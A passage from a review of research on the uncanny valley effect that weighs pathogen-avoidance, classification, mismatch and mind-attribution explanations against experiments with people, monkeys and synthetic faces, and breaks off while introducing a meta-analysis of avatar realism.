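Diekhof and colleagues' study, which measured an immune response, comes closest to a direct experiment. In virtual reality, each participant had to make ten characters at a bus stop smile by walking up to them, making eye contact and waiting about 15 seconds. One group met characters that became cross-eyed at close range, twisted their upper bodies unnaturally and smiled only with their mouths. A second group met improved versions of the same characters, and a third met simple cartoon figures. The team analyzed data from 66 people, 20 to 23 per group.

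Participants gave saliva samples before and after the task, and the team measured an antibody that helps protect the mouth and airways. Its average level rose from 22.9 to 50.8 micrograms per milliliter in the group that met the uncanny characters and hardly changed in the other two groups. Diekhof and colleagues conclude that people's bodies treated the flawed characters as a possible source of infection.

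There are reasons to doubt this result. The uncanny group started with the lowest average level, so some of the rise may have been a return to normal. After the task, the three groups' levels did not differ significantly. The improved characters also waved and nodded, so the flaws were not the only difference between the groups.

A bigger problem is that the antibody had no apparent connection with eeriness. The team predicted a larger rise in people who found the characters more uncanny, but didn't find one. On a questionnaire about uncanny feelings with a maximum score of 96, the group that saw the flawed characters averaged 9.7, compared with 11.0 for the improved characters and 9.1 for the cartoons. Diekhof and colleagues suggest that the immune response is automatic and doesn't require a conscious feeling. That is possible, but the uncanny valley effect is a conscious feeling, so an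 immune response that occurs without it can't do much to explain it.

The experiment also varied the characters' flaws, not people's concern about disease. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* concludes that pathogen avoidance lacks direct support as an explanation. A better test would have some participants read about a flu outbreak and others about an equally frightening danger, such as house fires, before all of them rate the same figures. If the explanation is right, the flu story should make near-human figures seem eerier but have little effect on plainly mechanical ones.

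### Mates, death and human distinctiveness

Three other accounts treat the uncanny valley effect as a response to a threat. The *mate-selection* account holds that people evolved to find signs of poor health or low fertility unattractive in a partner, and that androids show such signs by accident. In Diekhof and colleagues' experiment, the cartoon characters were by far the least attractive, at 10 out of 100 compared with 36 for the improved human characters, but they were no eerier than the improved humans, so unattractiveness alone isn't enough to make a character eerie. A defender could reply that nobody considers a cartoon a possible mate, and that the flawed human characters were both less attractive and eerier than the improved ones.

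According to the *mortality* account, a still or damaged android resembles a corpse and reminds viewers that they will die. This is close to Mori's guess about self-preservation, and it fits the result for animal reminder sensitivity well. Diekhof and colleagues found no difference in anxiety between their groups and take this as evidence against the mortality account. But their characters looked more awkward than dead, so the experiment was a poor test of it.

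The third account, that humanlike machines threaten human distinctiveness, doesn't require an evolved reaction. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten tested it more directly by comparing robots that looked more or less human, and found that the more humanlike robots seemed a greater threat to human identity. This doesn't show that those robots also seemed eerier. The account implies that only humans should experience the effect, since no other animal worries about being distinct from machines.

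### Monkeys and the limits of looking time

Studies of monkeys can test that implication. *Monkey visual behavior falls into the uncanny valley* (Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar, 2009) describes an experiment in which five long-tailed macaques saw real monkey faces, realistic synthetic ones and unrealistic synthetic ones. The monkeys spent the least time looking at the realistic synthetic faces. All five showed this pattern, according to *Monkeys fall into the uncanny valley* (Yong, 2009).

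Later studies have had mixed results. *Macaque Gaze Responses to the Primatar*, a test of a virtual macaque head, found no valley, and *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley* (Carp, Santistevan and colleagues, 2022) found very little sign of one. But *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions* (Siebert, Taubert and colleagues, 2020) found one for faces, and *Realistic monkey body animation reveals an uncanny valley in macaque body perception* (Martini, Bognár and colleagues, July 2026) reported the first valley for whole bodies.

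| Study | Monkeys | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar | 5 long-tailed macaques | Unrealistic, realistic and real faces | Least looking at realistic synthetic faces |
| *Macaque Gaze Responses to the Primatar* | 6 long-tailed and 3 rhesus macaques | Unrealistic, realistic and real faces | No valley |
| Siebert and colleagues | 8 rhesus macaques | Faces in five steps, from wireframe to real | Fewest looks at gray and furless faces |
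| Carp and colleagues | 11 rhesus macaques | Faces in five steps, all with hair and natural color | Almost no sign of a valley |
| Martini and colleagues | 8 rhesus macaques | Bodies in five steps, from wireframe to real | Fewest looks at gray bodies |

The choice of pictures probably explains much of the disagreement. Carp and colleagues point out that the earlier studies that found a valley included crude gray images. In the 2009 study, for example, the unrealistic face was gray and hairless with red pupils, so monkeys may have looked at it longer because it was strange. When Carp and colleagues kept hair and natural color at every level of realism, the number of looks barely changed. The main exceptions were that monkeys looked less often at the eyes of the most realistic artificial face when its expression was neutral, and more often at the empty part of the screen when any of the most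 realistic artificial faces appeared.

Martini and colleagues mainly aimed to build a convincing virtual macaque for brain research. They animated it with movements tracked from video of real monkeys, then made cruder versions by removing first the fur, then the color and texture, and finally everything but a wireframe. The number of looks fell significantly from the wireframe to the gray body, then rose significantly toward the real video. Movement did not deepen this valley. The statistical test for the fall and rise used individual observations instead of one average per monkey, so it may overstate the certainty of a result from only eight animals.

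In both this study and Siebert and colleagues' study, the monkeys avoided the cruder versions, while the most realistic avatar did about as well, or nearly as well, as the real monkey. Mori would have predicted the strongest avoidance for versions close to the real animal. Siebert and colleagues conclude that abnormal features, such as missing fur, put the monkeys off, rather than high realism. A defender of pathogen avoidance could say that a bald, gray macaque looks seriously ill. But it also looks unlike any macaque these animals had seen, which is enough for the perceptual accounts to explain the avoidance.

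Looking time can show that a monkey responds differently to two pictures, but not what it feels. Yong notes that the monkeys in the 2009 study may simply have been more attracted to the other faces. Princeton University's *Like humans, monkeys fall into the 'uncanny valley'* (2009), a press release about that study, describes them as frightened, which goes beyond what looking time can establish. Longer looking does not always indicate liking, either. Siebert and colleagues' monkeys looked most often at threatening faces, presumably because an angry macaque could be dangerous.

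The differences can also be tiny. During Siebert and colleagues' two-second clips, monkeys typically looked at the gray face for 1.65 seconds and the real one for 1.72. They looked at the gray face fewer times, but for longer each time. Martini and colleagues found the same pattern. In a clip of fixed length, a monkey that stares at one spot will make fewer looks than one that explores the picture, even if neither turns away.

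Facial expressions are more informative. Three of Siebert and colleagues' monkeys reacted visibly to the clips. They smacked their lips, a friendly gesture, mostly at the real monkey and the most realistic avatar, and bared their teeth in a fear grin mostly at the furless avatar. They usually didn't react to the wireframe. This is the best evidence that a flawed avatar can upset a monkey, but it comes from only three animals and suggests fear more than disgust.

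Even a reliable valley in monkeys would only make it unlikely that the effect depends entirely on human culture or ideas about machines. It would not show that disease is the cause, and Ghazanfar concluded only that evolutionary explanations are "tenable". Monkeys, like people, spend their lives looking at the faces of their own species, so they could learn the reaction. Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar preferred the idea that realistic faces raise expectations, which the faces' flaws then violate. Siebert and colleagues cite a study in which 12-month-old infants avoided an uncanny face but six-month-olds did not, which fits a reaction that depends on experience. They also point out that an evolved ability can develop late, as walking does.

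### Buildings, voices and trained eyes

Pathogen avoidance is least able to explain why things that can't be ill seem uncanny. People don't catch diseases from buildings or supercomputers, so if these can be eerie, something other than disease must be responsible in at least some cases. Diel and MacDorman's 2021 test of nine theories included buildings as well as animals for this reason. Diel and Lewis draw a similar conclusion from their greeble experiment, in which distorting the greebles made them more uncanny only to trained students.

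The disgust explanation applies less clearly to synthetic voices. A hoarse or congested voice can be a sign of illness, so a defender could argue that an odd synthetic voice also triggers a false alarm about disease. The same argument could apply to a robot's stiff walk, since people walk differently when they are sick. The eeriness of a voice that is too smooth or too evenly paced is harder to explain this way, because illness rarely makes anyone sound more polished.

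Slightly altered faces of familiar people raise another difficulty for the disgust explanation. *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions* argues that such changes needn't indicate disease, and that the same proportions might be acceptable in a stranger. But a change in a friend's face is often a better sign of illness than an unusual feature that a stranger may have had since birth. So if small changes look worse in familiar faces, that could support the pathogen-avoidance explanation.

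Defenders can also accept the greeble result. People aren't born knowing what a healthy face looks like, so any system for detecting disease has to learn what is normal, and it may occasionally apply that learning to the wrong things. This reply is reasonable, but if any departure from a learned norm can trigger the reaction, the account no longer predicts that symptom-like flaws will be worse than others. It then makes much the same predictions as the expertise account, and disease explains at most why the reaction evolved, not which figures people find eerie.

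## Experiments that compare the explanations

Most of the experiments described so far set out to test a single explanation, and a result that supports one explanation often supports its rivals too. To choose between the explanations, researchers need cases in which they predict different results. The explanations disagree on four points:

- **Whether eeriness needs something humanlike.** Houses have no feelings and carry no disease, so the mind and disgust explanations give no reason for a house to be eerie. Explanations based on learned patterns do allow for eerie houses.
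- **Whether it needs doubt about what the thing is.** Only the classification account requires this.
- **Whether it needs an attributed mind.** Only the mind explanation requires viewers to think about what a figure can feel.
- **How quickly it arises.** If perception alone produces eeriness, a glimpse should be enough. If viewers have to reason about the figure or change their minds about it, eeriness should take longer.

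### Cats, houses and upside-down eyes

In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) compared nine classes of theory in one experiment, whereas earlier researchers had tested one or two at a time. They relied heavily on the Thatcher illusion, in which turning only the eyes and mouth of a face upside down makes it look grotesque, but the altered face looks almost normal when the whole picture is upside down. This happens because people no longer process the spatial relations between the features (configural processing).

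In the same way, Diel and MacDorman flipped the eyes and mouths of people and cats, and the front doors and some of the windows of houses. They also used faces with extremely distorted proportions, people with severe facial disfigurements, diseased body parts, and greebles, the artificial objects from the training experiment described earlier. With the unaltered people, cats and houses, this made ten classes of five grayscale pictures each.

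Of 551 people who responded online, 136 met the criteria and completed the survey. Each rated all 50 pictures on sliding scales from 0 to 100. The eeriness score combined three of these scales: weird–dull, creepy–bland and eerie–routine.

"Threat avoidance" includes pathogen avoidance, and "psychopathy avoidance" is the idea that an android's false-looking emotions suggest a hostile or manipulative person. Atypicality, mismatch and category uncertainty each had a general and an extended version. In the extended versions of atypicality and mismatch, a flaw matters more in something more humanlike. In the extended version of category uncertainty, a few boundaries are especially important, such as the one between human and nonhuman.

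| Comparison | Difference in eeriness | Theories that did not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| People with flipped features and normal people | 49.1 | None |
| Cats with flipped features and normal cats | 30.9 | Mate selection, psychopathy avoidance |
| Houses with flipped features and normal houses | 13.0 | Mate selection, psychopathy avoidance, threat avoidance |
| Effect of flipping on people and on cats | 18.2 | General atypicality, mismatch and category uncertainty; novelty avoidance |
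| Effect of flipping on cats and on houses | 17.9 | The same four, plus mate selection and psychopathy avoidance |
| Distorted and normal faces | 55.1 | Both versions of category uncertainty |
| Greebles and familiar things | 26.7 | All except novelty avoidance |
| People with and without a disfigurement | 52.5 | Extended mismatch, both versions of category uncertainty, novelty avoidance |
| Diseased body parts and normal faces | 41.5 | The same four |

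All nine differences were statistically significant. The altered houses suggest that something can be eerie without looking human or even alive. But human likeness made the effect much stronger, even though the flipped parts took up the smallest share of the picture in human faces and the largest in houses.

It is less clear that people felt the same thing about the houses. A third of the eeriness score came from rating each house between dull and weird, and a house with an upside-down door is certainly more weird than dull. People also rated the altered houses about 6 points colder, so the difference wasn't only in how dull or weird they looked. Still, an odd house may only be puzzling, and Diel and MacDorman acknowledge that different mechanisms may cause people's aversion to altered houses and to androids.

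The ratings of faces with disfigurements are hard to explain with the classification account. The faces belonged to real people, and viewers had no obvious reason to doubt it, but they rated these faces almost as eerie as the digitally distorted ones. The ratings of diseased body parts are less informative, because Diel and MacDorman compared them with ratings of healthy faces instead of healthy versions of the same body parts.

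### Counting correct predictions

Diel and MacDorman gave each theory a point for each significant difference it predicted. Configural processing and extended atypicality scored eight out of nine, and threat avoidance scored seven. General atypicality and both versions of mismatch scored six. Extended category uncertainty, novelty avoidance, mate selection and psychopathy avoidance scored five, and general category uncertainty scored three.

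These scores are weak evidence about which theory is right. Every difference was significant, so no theory could lose points for predicting an effect that didn't appear. A theory could therefore score well by predicting many effects, even if it didn't explain them. For example, the simple claim that odd things are eerier than normal ones, especially if they look human, would have scored nine out of nine, higher than any of the theories compared.

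The count also doesn't distinguish a wrong prediction from no prediction. Mate selection implies that altered cats should not be eerie, but they were, so the result contradicts that theory. General atypicality also misses a point, but only because it makes no prediction about whether an altered person should be eerier than an altered cat.

The nine differences are also not independent. Four use the same five normal human faces for comparison, so an unusually pleasant set of faces would have increased all four. Two more are calculated from the results for people, cats and houses in the first three rows of the table.

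Some points depend on how one interprets a theory. Diel and MacDorman first suggest that a distorted face could fall on the boundary between human and nonhuman, which category uncertainty predicts would make it eerie. But they don't credit the theory with this result in their final count. If they had, its extended version would have scored six, the same as mismatch.

Configural processing and extended atypicality predicted the same eight differences and missed the same one, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. The success of extended atypicality is less impressive because Diel and MacDorman proposed it themselves, after earlier studies had shown that flaws look worse on more realistic faces. Threat avoidance differed from these two only on the altered houses, so its score of seven rather than eight depends on five pictures of houses.

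Turning the pictures upside down would have better separated the two leading explanations. An upside-down face with flipped eyes should lose most of its eeriness if configural processing is the cause, but keep much of it if an unusual feature is enough. Diel and MacDorman showed every picture upright, although they recommend that later studies test how turning faces upside down affects the valley. Diel and Lewis later found that distortion matters more in upright faces, which favors configural processing.

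Another problem for atypicality, which the count doesn't reflect, is that unusual features can be attractive. Diel and MacDorman cite evidence that slightly enlarged eyes make faces more attractive, and that makeup makes them much more attractive even though it makes some features look less realistic than others. Unless the theory specifies which departures from normal are eerie and which are appealing, it can explain almost any result after the fact, and the same objection applies to mismatch.

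Greebles were eerier than people, cats and houses. Neither leading theory predicted this, because viewers who have never seen a greeble don't know how its parts should be arranged, so nothing about it should look wrong to them. Only novelty avoidance predicted the result, but greebles may have seemed cold just because they are computer renderings. They were also less eerie than five of the other nine classes, so unfamiliarity alone probably isn't the main cause.

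### Conflicting features without confusion

In *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016) separated conflicting features from doubt about what something is, since the two usually occur together. They used photographs of six people, a dog, a parrot, a sports car, a camera, a washing machine and a water lily. For each photograph, they obtained or built a computer model and aligned it exactly with the image. They mixed the two versions by making parts of the photograph more or less transparent, which avoided the ghosting that spoils many morphs.

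For each subject pictured, the researchers made one series in which every feature became more realistic at the same rate. In a second series, the skin, nose and eyebrows of a human face became real first, while the eyes, eyelashes and mouth remained artificial. A third series reversed the order. The researchers could then compare pictures with the same average realism but different amounts of conflict between features. For example, they compared an otherwise real face that had artificial eyes and an artificial mouth with a face in which every feature was half real.

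The 548 students each saw three to five of the 12 subjects. They first classified each picture as real or computer-animated as quickly as they could, within three seconds, and later rated how eerie and warm it seemed.

The fully computer-generated versions were the eeriest, although people classified them fastest and with the most agreement. If doubt about category causes eeriness, the pictures that divided viewers most evenly should have been the eeriest. In the three series of human faces, the most ambiguous picture was 0.57 to 0.72 standard deviations less eerie than the eeriest one.

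Conflicting features did make people and animals eerier, but by less. Averaged over five degrees of conflict, artificial eyes and mouths in more realistic human faces raised eeriness by 0.26 standard deviations, and real eyes and mouths in more artificial ones raised it by 0.13. For animals, the increases were 0.14 and 0.24, respectively. For objects, both effects were close to zero.

This is stronger evidence against classification difficulty than for mismatch. The eeriest faces were the fully computer-generated ones, and MacDorman and Chattopadhyay had not deliberately created any conflict in them. They assume that even these faces were inconsistent in their realism, but they didn't measure it. Without that assumption, the mismatch account doesn't explain the largest difference in the experiment.

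The two variables were also still partly connected. Faces with conflicting features looked less real than their counterparts, so the point of greatest doubt moved toward the real end of the series. Some of the extra eeriness could come from the loss of realism rather than the conflict.

The result for objects is open to a similar doubt. Viewers had more trouble telling real objects from computer-generated ones, so many may not have noticed that a camera's lens was artificial. That could explain why conflicting realism did not make cameras and cars eerier, while upside-down doors and windows did make houses eerier. Another possible explanation is that a wrong arrangement disturbs people in a way that a mixture of real and artificial parts does not. A fair comparison would use conflicts that are as easy to see in a camera as in a face.

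MacDorman and Chattopadhyay also predicted that conflicts would have a larger effect in more humanlike things, but only three of six comparisons supported this. When the eyes and mouth were more realistic than the rest, conflict had a larger effect for the animals than for the people. The only animals were a dog and a parrot, so this reversal may be due to those particular pictures.

Defenders of the classification account responded with a revised theory, *stranger avoidance*. In this theory, people treat something they can't fit into a familiar category as a stranger, and avoid it in case it is dangerous. The most ambiguous picture needn't be the eeriest, because eeriness depends on the category people finally put it in. But the students had no trouble fitting the eeriest faces into a familiar category, computer animation.

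MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2017), in *Categorization-based stranger avoidance does not explain the uncanny valley effect*, argue instead that viewers perceive some features as belonging to one category and others as belonging to another, which produces prediction errors. They add that the same process could, in principle, explain dislike of blends between two animal species. Both sides now say that a half-dog, half-cat face is unpleasant because it has signs of two categories, but they disagree about whether the viewer has to be unsure what the animal is.

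### Where people are most confused

Mathur and colleagues tested the classification account on photographs of real robots and people. This is an important check because nobody had blended or edited the faces to create ambiguity. In their study of 182 faces, described earlier, 358 people also sorted each face as "robot" or "human". They did this about a week after rating how human the faces looked and about a week before rating likability.

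The team recorded how people moved the mouse. Someone who is sure of the answer tends to move straight to its button, while someone who is torn may waver or swerve toward the other button first. The three main measures of confusion were the number of times the cursor changed direction horizontally, its greatest distance from a straight path, and the area between that path and the actual one.

On the scale from −100 (mechanical) to 100 (human), viewers were evenly divided between "robot" and "human" at 42.5. These most ambiguous faces were not disliked on average. The least likable faces were at about −24, and viewers almost always called them robots. If confusion caused the valley, the least likable faces should have been close to the most ambiguous ones, but they were 66 points apart.

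The boundary, about 71% of the way from mechanical to human, is close to where Mori drew his valley. If the least likable faces had also been there, this experiment would have supported the classification account. The low point could be elsewhere in a different collection of faces, so it is important to repeat the test with new ones.

Mathur and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the relationship between human likeness and liking passes through confusion. Apart from confusion, raising human likeness by half a standard deviation from its average changed likability by about 30 points on a 200-point scale. The effect through confusion was between −0.6 and 2.8 points, depending on which of the three main measures they used.

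They conclude that confusion probably contributes very little. When they combined their three main measures, confusion accounted for 7% of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −19% to 65%. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial contribution.

Two of the three main mouse measures also peaked in an unexpected place, at a human-likeness score of 95, where the faces looked almost perfectly human. The third, the number of changes in direction, peaked at 34, near the boundary, as expected. People may have hesitated over the nearly perfect faces because they suspected a trick, in which case these two measures recorded caution as well as confusion. All three peaks were far from the least likable faces. The distance between the valley and the boundary is better evidence against the classification account than the mediation analysis is.

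These results agree with MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's, though the two teams used different pictures and methods. This agreement matters because MacDorman helped develop the mismatch account and is not a neutral judge of its main rival. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* also concludes that inconsistent realism explains the effect better than category uncertainty. Ambiguity may still make a picture slightly less likable, as it did in Ferrey and colleagues' line drawings, but a picture can be eerie without it.

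### Eerie in a twentieth of a second

Yam, Gong and Xu (2024), in *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, asked how long people need to see a face before it seems eerie. They used every other face from Mathur and colleagues' collection, for a total of 63 robots and 28 people. Participants in Singapore saw each face for either 50 milliseconds or three seconds, followed by a scrambled version for one second to prevent an afterimage. Participants then rated how attractive, eerie and natural the face had looked.

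The two groups gave nearly the same ratings. Eeriness averaged 4.70 out of 7 after 50 milliseconds and 4.59 after three seconds, not a statistically significant difference. In both groups, the eeriest faces were on the mechanical side of the scale. The group that saw the faces for longer rated them very slightly more attractive.

In a second experiment, 33 people classified the same faces as human or robot, first after the short exposure and then after the long one. The team measured disagreement among viewers as

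*V* = *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the proportion who answered "human". *V* is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when viewers are evenly divided. The average fell from 0.09 after the short exposure to 0.06 after the long one, while accuracy rose from 85% to 90%.

A shorter look made faces harder to classify without making them significantly eerier. Disagreement was also greatest at a human-likeness score of about 50 or 60, far from the eeriest faces. Yam, Gong and Xu put the peak in eeriness at about −50 in their results and about −25 in their discussion, but people usually recognize faces at either score as robots. This distance between the peaks is further evidence against the classification account, although it is not fully independent because the faces came from the same collection.

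The experiment shows that a face can seem eerie without people inspecting it at length, watching it move or interacting with it. The results are also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' dehumanization hypothesis. If androids are eerie because they soon stop looking alive, a longer look should make them eerier, but in this experiment it did not.

The result with 50-millisecond exposures doesn't rule out the mind explanation, however. The brain goes on processing a face after it disappears, and participants had as long as they liked to answer. Someone could glimpse an android, wonder whether it has feelings and only then decide that it was eerie. An impression of mind might also form very quickly, since people can judge how trustworthy a face looks after a tenth of a second.

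The sample was also small, with about 20 people in each group. The team planned the experiment to detect large effects, so failing to find a difference does not show that the groups were equal. The fitted curve for eeriness could bend only once, so it could show a peak but not Mori's full curve. Yam, Gong and Xu also note that they could not test mismatch directly, because they did not alter any features.

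### Whether eeriness needs an attributed mind

Attributed feelings can't explain why an altered house seems eerie, because people don't think houses have feelings. In Gray and Wegner's experiment, people found a supercomputer unnerving after reading that it could feel, even though it had no face that could look wrong. If both findings hold, attributing a mind to something can cause unease, but unease can also occur without it.

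Diel and MacDorman tested a related theory, that androids are eerie because people empathize with something they know is inanimate. If so, more empathetic people should react more strongly. Scores on a 40-item empathy questionnaire did not significantly predict eeriness, and the slight tendency was in the opposite direction. But a person's general capacity for empathy is different from their beliefs about what an android can feel. Diel and MacDorman state that they did not test theories based on attributed minds, so their experiment leaves out one of the main rival explanations.

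In 2024, MacDorman tested the mind explanation with a meta-regression, which relates the results of many experiments to differences between them, and a new experiment that had humanizing and dehumanizing conditions. He concluded that mind attribution contributes to the uncanny valley effect but is not its main cause.

Results from the other side of the debate are broadly compatible with that conclusion. In Yam, Bigman and Gray's experiments, how much people thought the robots could feel accounted for less than half of the difference in uncanniness between humanlike and mechanical robots.

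Defenders of the mind explanation can also reinterpret some of the perceptual evidence. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, a reply to MacDorman and Entezari's study of individual differences, argues that altered eyes are unsettling because of their connection to mind perception. It proposes that mind perception could link features of a robot, such as its eyes, to differences between viewers, such as autism.

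This fits one of MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's results well. Artificial eyes, eyelashes and mouths made human faces eerier than artificial skin, noses and eyebrows did, by 0.27 standard deviations, even though they covered a much smaller area. But people also spend more time looking at the eyes than at other features, so they may notice flaws there more easily. Researchers could separate these explanations by altering the eyes in equally noticeable ways that make a face seem more or less capable of feeling.

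### When two explanations become one

Mismatch and classification difficulty may not be separate causes at all. Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, treat both as forms of surprise. In information theory, the surprise of seeing something with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits, so rarer things are more surprising. The model defines affinity as the negative of surprise, averaged over what the viewer thinks the figure might be. With two categories, this gives

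*A* = −(*P*ᵣ*S*ᵣ + *P*ₕ*S*ₕ),

where *P*ᵣ and *P*ₕ are the probabilities that the figure is a robot or a human, and *S*ᵣ and *S*ₕ are how surprising it would be as one or the other.

Suppose, for example, that viewers are certain a figure is a robot, and that its appearance has a probability of 1/4 among robots. Its surprise is 2 bits, so *A* is −2. The appearance of a figure halfway between robot and human might have a probability of 1/64 in either category. Its surprise would be 6 bits in both cases, so *A* would fall to −6.

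Now suppose the first robot starts to move as fluidly as a human, which has a probability of 1/16 among robots. If appearance and movement are independent, the combination has a probability of 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64, and *A* is again −6. The fluid robot produces the same drop in affinity as the halfway figure, even though only the halfway figure is ambiguous.

In Honda and colleagues' simulations, both ambiguity and a mismatch between appearance and motion produced an uncanny valley. Its size and shape also depended on how uncertain the viewer's expectations were and how clearly the viewer could observe the robot. The model is useful to engineers because it turns vague advice into quantities they can adjust, but simulations can't show that surprise causes people's unease. The model also still needs to explain why a surprising face feels eerie when a surprising magic trick doesn't.

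### The explanations compared

The table treats inconsistent realism, atypical features and configural processing separately, because different experiments would decide between them.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Worst result | Experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent realism | Artificial eyes and mouths made faces eerier at the same average realism (MacDorman and Chattopadhyay) | The eeriest faces in that experiment had no deliberate mismatch | Measure mismatch in many real robot faces and test whether it predicts eeriness among those that look equally human |
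| Atypical features | Distorted faces were much eerier than normal ones (Diel and MacDorman) | Some unusual features, such as slightly enlarged eyes, are attractive | Specify in advance which unusual features will be eerie and which appealing, then test them on new faces |
| Configural processing | Training made rearranged greebles uncanny (Diel and Lewis) | Turning computer-generated faces upside down barely affected recognition (Diel and Lewis) | Alter the spacing of some faces and the coloring of others, then turn them all upside down; mainly the spacing flaws should become less eerie |
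| Classification difficulty | People slightly disliked ambiguous line drawings (Ferrey and colleagues) | The most ambiguous faces were not disliked on average (Mathur and colleagues) | Train two groups to put the boundary between robot and human at different points in the same series; the eeriest point should move with it |
| Attributed mind | Describing a robot as able to think and feel made it eerier in two large experiments (Grundke and colleagues) | Houses became eerier when their doors and windows were upside down (Diel and MacDorman) | Show flawed and flawless android faces, each described as able or unable to feel; the description should matter more than the flaws |
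| Disgust and disease | People more disturbed by corpses and mutilated bodies found androids eerier (MacDorman and Entezari) | An apparent immune response occurred without greater eeriness (Diekhof and colleagues) | Remind people of either disease or an equally frightening danger; only disease should make near-human faces eerier |

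## Synthetic faces and avatars

Designers can try to keep an AI system's face from seeming eerie by making it so realistic that viewers find nothing wrong with it, or so plainly stylized that viewers never judge it as a human face. Synthetic portraits have passed for photographs since at least 2022. Faces that move and talk are harder to make realistic because their movement must also be convincing.

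### Two ways to avoid the valley

One argument for realism is that people rarely find real faces eerie. If flaws cause the eeriness, a face without flaws shouldn't seem eerie, and graphics software leaves fewer flaws each year. A detailed face can also show small lip movements that a cartoon face can't, and a patient may expect a virtual doctor to look like a doctor. A 2021 experiment by Higgins and others, described in *I don't like my avatar* (Liu, Haque and Yumak, 2025), supports the case for realism. Viewers found photorealistic characters made with Epic Games' MetaHuman software more attractive and less eerie than less detailed ones.

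The case for stylization is that designers of a realistic avatar have to get everything right at once, including skin, eyes, lips, gestures and timing, and one poor feature can spoil the rest. Viewers of a cartoon have no exact standard to compare it with, and may take a flaw for part of the style. Mori likewise told designers to stop at the first peak. Stylized avatars are also quicker to make. Liu and colleagues needed about three hours to build and animate each realistic avatar, and about 40 minutes for each cartoon one.

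Angela Tinwell, who studied game characters at the University of Bolton, went further and argued that realistic characters will always fall short. In *Bridging the Uncanny*, Tinwell and Grimshaw (2009) proposed replacing the uncanny valley with an *uncanny wall*, because viewers get better at spotting the tricks behind graphics as the graphics improve. Tinwell repeated the prediction that viewers "will always stay one step ahead" in Times Higher Education's *Unheimlich manoeuvres in the race to make CGI real*.

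The evidence for the wall was a survey of 100 people, mostly students of game design and related subjects, who watched clips of 14 virtual characters and one human. Realistic characters that others had praised for crossing the valley seemed less familiar to them than the human did. This shows that the graphics of 2009 had flaws, but one survey can't establish that viewers will keep noticing flaws as graphics improve.

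The idea also failed a small test in the same survey. If exposure makes people more discerning, those who play a lot of video games or build 3D models should have judged the characters more harshly, but their ratings hardly differed from other people's. The test was weak, since only three of the 100 participants had no experience of video games. Tinwell and Grimshaw also cite researchers who expected that people would instead get used to realistic characters and find them less uncanny.

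### Portraits that pass for photographs

AI-generated portraits were the first serious problem for the uncanny wall. In 2022, Nightingale and Farid showed 315 people a mix of real photographs and faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on photographs of faces. They classified 48% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A separate group rated the synthetic faces slightly more trustworthy than the real ones (4.82 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale). In 2023, Miller and colleagues found that White participants judged 66% of White AI faces to be human, but only 51% of real White faces, an effect they called "AI hyperrealism". Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, conclude from such findings that people cannot depend on a sense of the uncanny to protect them from synthetic faces.

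Their own experiment gave a very different result with newer generators. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each classified 20 portraits from a pool of 70 real photographs, 70 images from ChatGPT-4o and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. They got 85% right on average. People who said they often saw AI-generated images did somewhat better than others, which is consistent with Tinwell's prediction.

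This result is only weak evidence for the uncanny wall, though. Two-thirds of the pool was artificial, so if the trials reflected the pool, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The earlier studies used a generator that made only faces, whereas these pictures came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, which can depict almost anything. Participants who looked for odd textures or a painting-like appearance were more accurate than those who didn't, so these portraits apparently had a recognizable look. Viewers may have improved since 2022, or these pictures may have been easier to spot.

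How accurately people tell generated images from real ones depends heavily on which images researchers choose. Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people. The generated images, which did not all show faces, came from 2024 versions of diffusion models, a newer kind of generator than StyleGAN2. Accuracy varied with the complexity of the scene, the type of fault in the image, the viewing time and whether people had hand-picked the image.

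Even among portraits from a single generator, some look much more real than others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) had to use a separate study to find Stable Diffusion portraits that viewers would reliably recognize as artificial. So there is no single answer to whether people can spot an AI face, and results for the generators of July 2025 are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

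### Undetected is not the same as less eerie

Kim and Kim measured only detection, which is a poor measure of eeriness. A viewer can recognize a portrait as artificial from a misshapen earring without finding it creepy, or be unsettled by a face they know is real. These studies therefore don't show whether faces that fool people also seem less eerie than faces that don't.

Nightingale and Farid's trustworthiness ratings are the closest evidence on whether synthetic faces seem eerie. If people trust synthetic faces slightly more than real ones, the faces probably don't seem eerie to most viewers. But a face could seem both trustworthy and eerie, and the people who rated trustworthiness were not the ones who tried to tell synthetic faces from real ones.

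Di Natale, Simonetti and colleagues (2023), in *Uncanny valley effect*, reviewed 11 studies and found that viewers judged virtual faces eerier than real ones. The virtual faces were older ones from video games and 3D graphics software, so the review can't show whether modern AI portraits also seem eerie.

Simply comparing the AI faces that people missed with those they caught would be misleading, because someone who finds a face eerie may call it artificial for that reason. The undetected faces would then seem less eerie only because the eerie ones had been caught. There is a hint of this in Kim and Kim's data, where phone users who reported relying on feeling or intuition were about two percentage points more accurate.

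A better test would use one group to identify AI portraits that nearly everyone takes for real, and another to rate the eeriness of those portraits and of real photographs without knowing that any were artificial. If both sets of images were rated equally eerie, realism would have solved the problem for still images. The experiment would also test Mori's so far untested claim that liking recovers once a figure is indistinguishable from a person.

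### What 13 studies of avatars can show

For avatars, the broadest comparison is a network meta-analysis. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, combined 13 studies with 2,343 participants. They sorted the avatars into three levels of realism:

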